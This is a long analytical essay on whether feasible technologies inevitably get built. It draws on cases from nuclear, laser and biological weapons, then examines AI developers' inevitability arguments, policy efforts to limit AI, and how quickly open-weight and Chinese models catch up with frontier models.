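In 1954 Edward Teller told the General Advisory Committee that Livermore was considering a bomb with the energy of ten billion tons of TNT. That is about 670,000 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb and 200 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded, which the Soviet Union tested in 1961. In principle, designers could make a hydrogen bomb that large by adding stages, each igniting the next. One committee member was shocked by the contamination such a bomb would cause. Isidor Rabi, who had succeeded Oppenheimer as chairman, thought the proposal was an advertising stunt.

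No one has built it in 72 years, although the leading designer of hydrogen bombs thought it was feasible and the American government could have paid for it. Formally, this is the clearest counterexample to the strong form of the claim, that every feasible weapon gets built.

It is hard to see why the military would have paid for Teller's enormous bomb when many smaller ones would do more damage. By the rule that DuBridge used in 1949, a thousand bombs of ten megatons each would have the same total energy as Teller's bomb but destroy ten times the area. They would also fit on ordinary aircraft.

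### Blinding lasers

By the 1990s several countries had lasers that could permanently blind a soldier at a distance. The American army was developing one that fitted on a rifle, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable model for sale. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned against such weapons for years, arguing that deliberately blinding people was cruel beyond any military need. In October 1995 governments meeting in Vienna adopted a protocol against these weapons, and the Defense Department canceled the rifle laser at about the same time.

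The protocol forbids governments to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. It does not forbid research or production, and it allows lasers for other military purposes, such as aiming weapons or disabling sensors, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. It also allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

These exceptions made the protocol easy to accept, because armies gave up one cruel effect and kept most of their uses for lasers. They also had reason to protect their own soldiers from being blinded. Although the weapon was nearly ready, some armies wanted it, and it was cheap enough to spread quickly, no army is known to have made blinding a regular method of war since. Disgust and publicity probably contributed more to restraint here than in any of the nuclear cases.

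### The American renunciation of biological weapons

The United States had a biological weapons program from the Second World War onward, with stockpiles and production plants. On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced the whole program, limited American research to defensive work such as immunization, and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of the existing weapons. Leitenberg (2014) calls the decision "highly unusual and unanticipated" in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, an account he gave Congress. The government destroyed the stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the plants to other uses.

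Nixon acted after a National Security Council review in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep an offensive capability. Other advisers argued that the weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle. They also argued that biological weapons might be cheap enough for countries that could never afford a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had more to lose than to gain from showing others how to make them. Nixon also faced public pressure, because the army's chemical weapons had caused a scandal in 1968, when thousands of sheep died near a test site in Utah.

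Nixon won praise for giving up biological weapons, which he did not expect to need. According to his speechwriter William Safire, he said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

The worry about teaching others was justified. Leitenberg finds that Soviet scientists had learned from American publications and that nearly every line of later Soviet research had a precursor in the American program.

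### The Soviet program after the 1972 convention

Britain, which had also given up its program, proposed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, because negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together, but changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspections. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on April 10, 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

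By Leitenberg's account, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The program eventually had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a new organization that pretended to be civilian. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, calls it "by far the largest and most sophisticated such program" of any nation.

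If governments build weapons mainly because a rival has them, the Soviet Union should have lost interest when the United States stopped. Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the main history of the program with Leitenberg, looks for other reasons. The documents on the decision remain secret, so he relies largely on interviews and memoirs. In Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, six factors stand out:

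- An older program, dating from 1928, gave supporters an institutional base.
- A large civilian biotechnology industry could hide the work.
- Leading biologists told the Politburo that the country needed the new techniques of genetic engineering for weapons.
- The armed forces usually wanted whatever new military technology the West had, and they had plenty of money.
- The General Staff thought such weapons might be decisive in some wars against the United States or China.
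- The leadership had good reason to think it could keep the program secret.

Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and Soviet biologists wanted money to modernize it. Zilinskas writes that they were not particularly interested in biological weapons but knew that "playing the military card" was their best chance. Unlike the scientists Oppenheimer described, who were attracted to an elegant weapon, they offered the government a weapon so that it would pay for their science.

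Rivalry still had a role, because the biologists told the Politburo that the United States was doing similar work. The United States had stopped, but its government may have encouraged that belief. From 1965 the FBI and the army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they kept sending messages through a double agent saying that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

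Leitenberg calls this operation incomprehensibly foolish but concludes that it did not affect the Soviet decision. He interviewed former Soviet officials and senior scientists from the program, and found no mention of the operation in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992. The papers are weak evidence because they date from at least fifteen years after the decision. The interviews are stronger evidence, although few people knew why the leadership had acted. The false messages at least made it harder for anyone in Moscow to argue that the Americans had really stopped.

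The program remained largely hidden for almost two decades. In 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk died after an accident at a military biological facility, and the government blamed contaminated meat. In October 1989 the director of a major research institute defected to Britain and described the program. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied that it existed. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) describes internal documents in which the leadership debated how to cover up the program.

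In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program existed and promised to abolish it. But he left the same military officials in charge, and they undermined him. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories, but its negotiators dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. After Putin came to power, the government again said that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. In 2016 Zilinskas reported that the military laboratories were as secret as in Soviet times, and he could not say whether offensive work was continuing. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reports a later State Department finding that Russia, China and North Korea had failed to comply with the convention.

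The Soviet program supports the doubts that Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants had in 1946 about a ban that depends on promises. The convention had no inspectors, and a biological laboratory is much easier to disguise than a uranium plant. The program also counts against his view that secrecy fails, because it was very large and still stayed hidden from most of the world. However, the secrecy meant that the Soviet Union could not use these weapons to deter countries that did not know about them.

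The American record offers more evidence that states can show restraint. Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and the United States did not rebuild its arsenal when it learned that the Soviet Union had cheated for years. Other countries had less reason than the United States to feel safe without biological weapons, yet most joined the convention and are not known to have broken it.

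### Maas's survey of abandoned technologies

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has been collecting cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. In a comment on an online forum, he said the list had about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more analysis. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives a preliminary argument and examples, including American plans for missile defenses in space, weather control in the Vietnam War, an early Soviet computer network, and a project to put half a billion copper needles into orbit to reflect radio signals.

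Maas finds that officials sometimes rejected or abandoned a technology because they thought, rightly or wrongly, that it would not work, would cost too much or would duplicate something they already had. In other cases the causes were political upheaval, rivalry between institutions or diplomatic bargaining. He finds that worries about risk, treaty commitments, a country's reputation or public pressure really drove the decision in only "a few cases".

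He also argues that people underestimate how common restraint is, because they remember the weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed, while canceled projects get little mention or leave no public record. When people hear of a canceled project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced to build it.

Maas is probably right about the direction of the error, but it is much harder to say what follows from it, because the forgotten projects must include many bad ideas. A thousand canceled weapons that nobody much wanted would be little evidence of how governments treat one they badly want. A longer list also helps only if its explanations are right, and some of them are doubtful. Maas attributes the end of nuclear ramjet missiles to concerns about risk and treaty commitments, but in 1964 the lack of a military requirement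 mattered at least as much. He suggests that American drivers gave up electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because gasoline cars seemed more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a simpler explanation.

### Cheaper substitutes

A determinist has a strong answer to all these cases. Governments want to be able to do certain things, such as destroy a distant city, and don't care which weapon does it. Once they have a good one, they drop the others. Arms races normally work this way, and dropping a weapon for this reason no more shows restraint than a company's cancelling a product does. Nixon could give up biological weapons because he had hydrogen bombs. The one time American advisers seriously proposed renouncing an enormously powerful weapon, in 1949, the President overruled them within three months. On this view, nobody has ever given up a decisive weapon that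 had no substitute, and only such a case would tell us anything about the next decisive weapon.

| Weapon | What governments had instead | What the substitute does not explain |
|---|---|---|
| Radiological weapons | Chemical weapons and nuclear fallout | Very little |
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Ballistic missiles and ordinary bombers | Very little |
| Project Pluto | Ballistic missiles | Why Russia revived the idea |
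| 10-gigaton bomb | Many smaller hydrogen bombs | Nothing |
| Blinding lasers | Ordinary weapons and temporary dazzlers | Why governments banned a weapon that was almost ready |
| Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons, in a few countries | Why most countries without nuclear weapons did without these too |

This answer explains most of the cases without self-denial, but it also gives up the strong form of the feasibility claim. The determinist now claims that a feasible weapon gets built if it is clearly better than the alternatives, which is a claim about what governments want.

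As with the willing team in the weak form, the judgment of a weapon's value must have been made before the decision. Where such judgments exist, experts often disagreed. McNamara disagreed with the congressmen and engineers who thought Pluto was an excellent weapon. American officials decided that biological weapons were of little use at almost the same time as the Soviet General Staff decided that they might be decisive. Both governments had large nuclear arsenals, so having nuclear weapons as a substitute cannot alone explain why the United States stopped its biological weapons program while the Soviet Union expanded its own.

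The determinist's answer is weakest for biological weapons. For a country without nuclear weapons, they might have been the cheapest way to threaten a stronger enemy, as Nixon's advisers feared. Iraq built a secret arsenal before the 1991 Gulf War, but few other such countries are known to have done the same. Some of those that didn't had no serious enemy, and others feared retaliation or relied on an ally, just as with nuclear weapons. Moral disgust seems to have mattered too, though nobody can measure how much. And since the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, there may be programs that outsiders have not found.

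Blinding lasers are a partial counterexample to Oppenheimer's view that feasible weapons get built, because governments did not simply lose interest in them. They would be a stronger counterexample if armies had expected to win battles with them.

Maas does not think his cases show that restraint would be easy to repeat with AI. In the Verfassungsblog essay, he lists features that seem to have helped governments stop a project on their own: the technology needed many years of work for an uncertain reward and earned no money along the way, one institution controlled it, or the public disliked it. Pluto had the first two. The Defense Department was its only possible customer and it had no use until it flew, so the department could end it by not requesting it. Maas considers these features weak or absent in AI, and says AI also lacks many of the features that have helped countries agree to ban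 a weapon.

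## AI developers who say the technology will be built anyway

Several AI developers have used the claim that feasible technologies get built to explain why they work on something they consider dangerous, and two of them drew on Oppenheimer's words. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, used Oppenheimer's sentence about things that are "technically sweet". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, paraphrased another of Oppenheimer's sentences.

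### What Hinton, Altman and Amodei said

In 2015 Hinton told the philosopher Nick Bostrom that he did not expect AI before 2070 and was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would misuse it. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Khatchadourian (2015) recounts the conversation in *The Doomsday Invention*, a magazine profile of Bostrom.

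In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton told the *New York Times* that when people used to ask how he could work on a potentially dangerous technology, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's "technically sweet" remark. The newspaper added that he no longer did so. In the same interview, which Fortune (2023) quotes, he said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He had replaced a reason based on the pleasure of the work with one based on other people's behavior.

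Altman told the *New York Times* that "technology happens because it is possible". The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) dates the remark to 2019 and says he was consciously paraphrasing Oppenheimer. New York Magazine's *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age* (2023) repeated the remark and noted that he liked to tell reporters he and Oppenheimer shared a birthday.

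Altman's version most closely resembles the Oppenheimer sentence that Rhodes used as an epigraph, which says that the deep things in science are found because it was possible to find them. Altman writes about technology instead of science, and says that things "happen" rather than that they are found. Unlike a law of physics, which may be there for anyone to discover, a data center requires somebody to decide to pay for it.

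Altman has also used the idea that AI will be built anyway to tell the public what choices it has. At a San Francisco event in 2023 he said, "I can lie to you and say, 'Oh, we can totally stop it,'" but did not finish the thought. He promised to slow the AI revolution as much as he could, and wanted people to agree on what AI should never do.

Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, made a longer argument in a January 2026 essay. He warned that AI could do enormous damage and called the coming period "both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). He wrote that the idea of stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable" because the recipe for powerful AI was too simple and authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies stopped. He was urging governments to act quickly, but his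 argument also defends Anthropic's decision to keep building. Quartz read the essay partly as an attempt to present Anthropic as the only company voicing its worries publicly.

### Three arguments and their counterparts in 1945

These statements mix three arguments: people are drawn to discovery, a rival will build the technology anyway, and it is better for a careful developer to build it than a careless one. Oppenheimer mentioned a version of each in his farewell speech at Los Alamos, when he listed curiosity, fear that the enemy would get it first, and the feeling that the bomb was safer in American hands.

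Curiosity explains Hinton's early career well. He spent years in universities on methods that few people thought promising, much as physicists studied neutrons before any government was interested. Curiosity explains less once the work needs billions of dollars, but it may remain a motive for longer in AI than it did in the bomb project. Physicists had learned most of the fundamental physics of fission before anyone built a factory, whereas AI researchers often find out what a model can do only after paying to train it.

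In *Why would anyone build it?*, the legal scholar Tallarita (2026) finds the argument about rivals in Frisch and Peierls's 1940 memorandum. They said the bomb would probably kill so many civilians that it might be unsuitable for Britain to use. But they also said that Germany might be developing one, that no shelter would protect people from it, and that the best reply was to threaten to use one in return. Amodei's worry about authoritarian countries is similar.

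This comparison has two problems. A threat to reply in kind works only if each side controls its own weapon. If the danger is an AI that its makers cannot control, a second one adds to the danger. The second problem is that many of the rivals are American companies. A single US law could cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, whereas no US law could have stopped the German project.

The careful-builder argument was part of OpenAI's founding in 2015. According to New York Magazine, its founders hoped to take the lead with a safe AI before less scrupulous people could make a harmful one. OpenAI also promised that if a project that shared its values and concern for safety came close to human-level AI first, it would help that project instead of competing with it. In 1945 there was one builder that considered itself careful, whereas now anyone with enough money can claim to be one. Former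 OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 partly because they wanted to be more careful, and each new company of this kind gives the others another competitor to worry about.

Jacob Coxon's experience counts against the argument. Philbrick (2026) reports that Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic because of its reputation for caring more about safety, then quit Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". One employee's judgment cannot settle the matter, but Coxon had trained models at Anthropic and had chosen it for the reason the argument gives.

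Even a company that stays careful would need a way to turn its lead into rules that others accept. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946 but could not get the Soviet Union to accept its terms.

### What profit changes

The comparison with 1945 is weakest on money. The Manhattan Project had one customer, and nobody at Los Alamos expected to get rich by selling bombs. Du Pont, which built the plutonium plant at Hanford, took a fee of one dollar. OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because building AI was so expensive, and capped its first investors' profits at a hundred times what they put in. It soon raised a billion dollars from Microsoft, whose investment later reached $13 billion, according to Alta. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who worries about losing control of AI, told senators in 2023 that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion,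 "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward".

The contrast is less sharp for the decades after 1945. *Strange Stability* (Matias, 2026) describes the historian Benjamin Wilson's new book of the same name. Wilson finds that Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government, campaigning for arms control in public and working for weapons makers in private. Still, weapons needed a government buyer, and Project Pluto ended when the Defense Department stopped requesting money for it. An AI company can keep operating with money from customers and investors, even if no government wants its product.

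Amodei's essay calls the money to be made from AI a "trap" because it makes restraint so hard. But profit also gives governments a means of control they did not have over Stalin. They can tax a product, make its seller pay for the harm it does, or ban its sale.

### Tallarita and Gibbons on the nuclear parallel

Tallarita searched Rhodes's history of the bomb for reasons scientists built something they thought could destroy civilization. He concluded that superintelligent AI, if feasible, is extremely likely to be built for some of the same reasons. Besides the pull of science and the fear of an enemy, he lists national prestige and a failure of imagination. Countries treat the bomb as a mark of power and resent being told to do without it. People who understand a danger may still not believe in it. In 1904 the chemist Frederick Soddy told an audience that whoever controlled the energy in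 atoms could destroy the earth, but he did not think this was likely to happen. Tallarita admits that he has worried about AI since 2015 without meaningfully changing his life.

Tallarita's evidence comes mostly from the one wartime project that succeeded. Germany and Sweden also had interested scientists and a frightening enemy, and neither built a bomb. The motives he finds are real, but a book about Los Alamos cannot show how often people with such motives fail or stop.

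In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) thinks that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy. She accepts that they draw attention to the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may help people do great harm. But an AI model, unlike a nuclear weapon, is released to the public, and the harm comes later, through what many users do with it. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats, which a race would not allow.

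She also objects to calls for a new Manhattan Project. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that companies use such comparisons to make limits on their power look unpatriotic.

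Tallarita and Gibbons disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because he compares the builders' motives while she compares the technologies and the policies they need. Even if AI developers think much as the physicists did, a government program modeled on the Manhattan Project would still be a bad idea. No private company would have paid for a bomb, and AI does not have that problem. The commission also adopted the project's fear of a rival, which was its least reliable part. The Alsos Mission, an Allied team that followed the armies through Europe to investigate the German project, did not find out until November 1944 that Germany had no bomb within reach. The work continued even then, and Klare (2025) points out in *Trump’s AI Deregulation Is His Oppenheimer Moment* that Los Alamos sped up after Germany had surrendered. A country that wants to learn from this should find out early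 what its rival is doing and be ready to slow down if the threat is small.

### Two studies of inevitability

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied how people talked about AI at six hearings of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024. She grouped passages from about 15 hours of testimony into themes and found three recurring ideas: AI will bring tremendous benefits, it is inevitable, and American companies must lead because they carry American values.

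William Dally, the chief scientist of the chip maker NVIDIA, made the clearest statement of inevitability, saying that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" and that software can go anywhere in the world "at the press of a button". Altman was less direct. By Leach's account, he presented only two options, releasing AI gradually so that people could get used to it or building it in secret and releasing it all at once, and did not mention the option of not building it. Senator Cory Booker said there was "no way to put this genie in the bottle". Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said of a proposed pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the industry to a gold rush.

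Leach argues that industry witnesses shaped what the senators thought was possible. Her quotations show that both groups talked the same way, but not who influenced whom. Booker spoke of the genie at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker did not get the image from Dally. Leach gives examples without counting how often each idea came up, and she seems to have done the coding alone. She also makes the senators sound more passive than they were. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to get a license to develop the most advanced models, and Altman had already suggested licensing at the first hearing. These proposals show that people who believe nobody can stop AI may still try to regulate it.

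Her best point is that industry witnesses contradicted themselves by saying that nobody could stop AI, but also that strict rules might hold back innovation. If rules can slow AI in the United States, its pace there is partly a political choice. A company could answer that rules would slow only American firms while foreign rivals continued, but that claim needs evidence about those rivals.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) trace the idea much further back. They read a century of predictions about technology and sort writers by how sure they are that AI will transform society. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams took the doubling of coal production as evidence for a general law of acceleration, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published what they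 call the first statement that machines would inevitably cause a break in history. He said the technical route was unpredictable but unimportant.

Ten years later Vinge added that superintelligent machines would give their owners such an advantage that everyone would try to be first. Bostrom was more cautious in 2009, calling the transformation likely if technical trends continued and superintelligence proved feasible, but he would not guarantee either condition.

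Fisher and Severini conclude that much of the dispute is more about history and philosophy than computers, and that believing in the transformation creates pressure to get there first. Their method suits the first conclusion better than the second, because reading what people wrote can show where an idea came from but not whether it made any company spend more.

### Whether the belief helps to make itself true

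Critics of the industry often dispute the claim that the technology will be built anyway. *The Guardian* article answers Altman with "technology happens because people make it happen". The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes worldwide limits on how capable AI may become.

An example with invented numbers shows when the critics are right. Suppose two companies can each build a dangerous AI or hold back, and each values the outcomes as follows.

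| Outcome for one company | Value if the prize is small | Value if the prize is large |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It builds alone | 3 | 5 |
| Both build | 2 | 2 |
| Its rival builds alone | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* on average. With a small prize, building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so each company will hold back only if it trusts the other enough to put *p* above two thirds. In this case, a widespread belief that everyone will build is enough to make everyone build. With a large prize, building is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is always more than 4*p*, so both companies will build even if they trust each other completely.

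Amodei and the critics disagree largely about which column describes AI. The enormous profits on offer are a reason to fear it is the second. A government can still change the numbers, for example by fining a company that builds. Inspections would help in the first column by giving each side more reason to trust the other.

The history of the bomb has an example of the first kind. In 1939 Joliot's group in Paris refused to stop publishing, partly because it doubted that others would keep quiet, and its refusal ended the agreement. Einstein's 1939 letter to Roosevelt is a more famous but less convincing example. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) cites it as a warning that set off the race Einstein feared, but the letter led to very little spending, and the large sums came three years later for other reasons.

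Developers can reply that a forecast may be right for reasons unrelated to who believes it. Several physicists thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another, without needing to believe it was inevitable. Forecasts can also provoke resistance, as when Kennedy argued for a test ban partly by warning that many countries would soon have the bomb.

### Attempts to halt or limit advanced AI

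Senator Bernie Sanders talks as if AI were unstoppable but is trying to stop it. Technology and Society criticizes him for describing AI, in an October 2025 video, as an outside force acting on society. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine *Reason*, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits thought to lead to it, and pause advanced AI development. Coxon had resigned that month, and *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that dozens of politicians around the world responded by calling for new safety rules. The bill has not become law, and if it did, it would address competition among American companies but not from China.

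Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked for less in a call his office published on November 30, 2026. He wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and Britain plans to pursue that agreement when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. A country could sign on to this principle and keep building more capable systems.

The talks between the United States and China matter most for the argument about rivals, because Amodei wrote that he could not see how to persuade authoritarian countries to stop. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America did not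 find this in any of the written statements. The talks suggest that China's leaders also see a danger in AI, so they might accept some limits. But the American and Soviet talks of 1946 failed even though both governments said they wanted to get rid of atomic bombs.

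## How fast AI capability spreads from the leaders

No company has a monopoly on advanced AI like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb until 1949. Several companies sell frontier models, the most capable models of their time, and others publish slightly weaker ones that anyone can download. One or two American companies usually reach each new level of ability first, so the monopoly claim can still be tested by measuring how long developers in China, or developers who publish their models, take to match them. Most measurements from 2026 put this lag at three to eight months, compared with four years between the first American and Soviet atomic bombs.

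### The lag in 2026

People can use a closed model only through a service that its maker controls. The maker of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best of each kind on December 3. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, with 337 points on a general index of AI ability. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Since the best closed models are American, 93 days is also roughly the gap between the United States and China on this index, unless a Chinese company has a better closed model.

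Other measurements mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI compared open and closed models on an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, give separate estimates for hacking skills. CAISI, the American government's testing center, evaluated a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Digital Watch reported the result in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

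| Source | Models compared | Ability | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed | General | January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American | General | From 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American | General | April 2026 | 8 months |
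| AISI | Open-weight and closed | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Open-weight and closed | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The evidence is mixed on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking through most of 2025, so that lag had narrowed by July. But the lag Epoch measured in general ability rose slightly from its average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

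### Why the estimates differ

For each day, Epoch finds the open-weight model with the highest score so far. It then finds the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better, and counts the days since. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled test results, and treats the open model as having caught up if it scores higher than the closed model in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. Under this generous test, the average lag is four months. It rises to six months if the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's.

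A simple calculation also supports the longer figure. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points and has measured the frontier rising by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals about seven months of progress. At 6 points a year, the pace of models without the newer training in step-by-step reasoning, the same gap would equal 16 months. When the leaders speed up, the lag in months can shrink even if the gap in ability stays the same.

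Companies release models weeks or months apart, and a follower's score rarely equals a leader's exactly. The blogger scaling01 notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that matching the follower with the leader's model that scores just above it makes the lag look too short, while using the one just below makes it look too long. He prefers to compare smooth trend lines fitted to the scores of each. The lag also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later because no better open-weight model had appeared.

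The choice of tests may matter more than any of this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen. Epoch suspects that makers of open models do this more, so its own estimate of the gap may be too low.

All of these figures compare public models. Axios reported in November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A rival three months behind a company's latest public model could therefore be much further behind its best internal one.

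### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights on July 27. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models in a test of building web pages and other user interfaces. It also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship in a broader comparison of written answers, at a 40 percent lower cost. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Some analysts cited in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) now thought the gap could narrow to weeks.

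The Axios headline went too far. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* places the model just behind the two American leaders on many benchmarks, and Raschka's index puts it 95 days behind when its weights came out. It did much worse at hacking, scoring 32.2 percent in a preliminary British and American test on which the top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. CAISI cautioned that Kimi's overall hacking score was less certain than the others because it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

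Even so, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that Kimi K3 and another Chinese model, GLM 5.3, can do many of the programming jobs that customers pay Anthropic for, whereas nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. If so, open models have gained more in usefulness than their lag on benchmarks suggests.

### How capability spreads

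Published research is the oldest channel. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, and Chinese companies could use it as freely as American ones. Companies that use a published design still have to train their own models, which is the expensive part.

Open weights remove that step. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, but running the finished model takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. The borrowing also goes both ways. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

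People who change jobs take their tacit knowledge with them, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can push the frontier forward, so even a few of them changing jobs might matter. But it is hard to separate what a new employee contributed from what the company would have worked out anyway.

As costs fall, a capability reaches people who could never have been the first to develop it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. In AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, a run at list prices cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the cheapest model did not get as far into the network.

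### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, so a developer can pay for an expensive answer once and use it many times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents and found that the practice had moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). In one early example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

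In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' output to build competitors. American officials had already complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, saying some of it might be intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against real theft, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they do not tell companies to distill American models.

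AsiaOne also reports a disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official said Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, since copying would strengthen the case for tighter American controls and hurt the reputation of Chinese companies.

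Kimi K3's uneven results are some evidence for each side. A model trained on another's answers learns mainly the skills those answers contain, and The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. Less computing power or different priorities could also explain that weakness. But Kimi K3 beat the American models in the web-design test, which is hard to explain by copying alone. Distillation has probably shortened the lag, but there is no good estimate of by how many months.

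### How quickly the computing requirement falls

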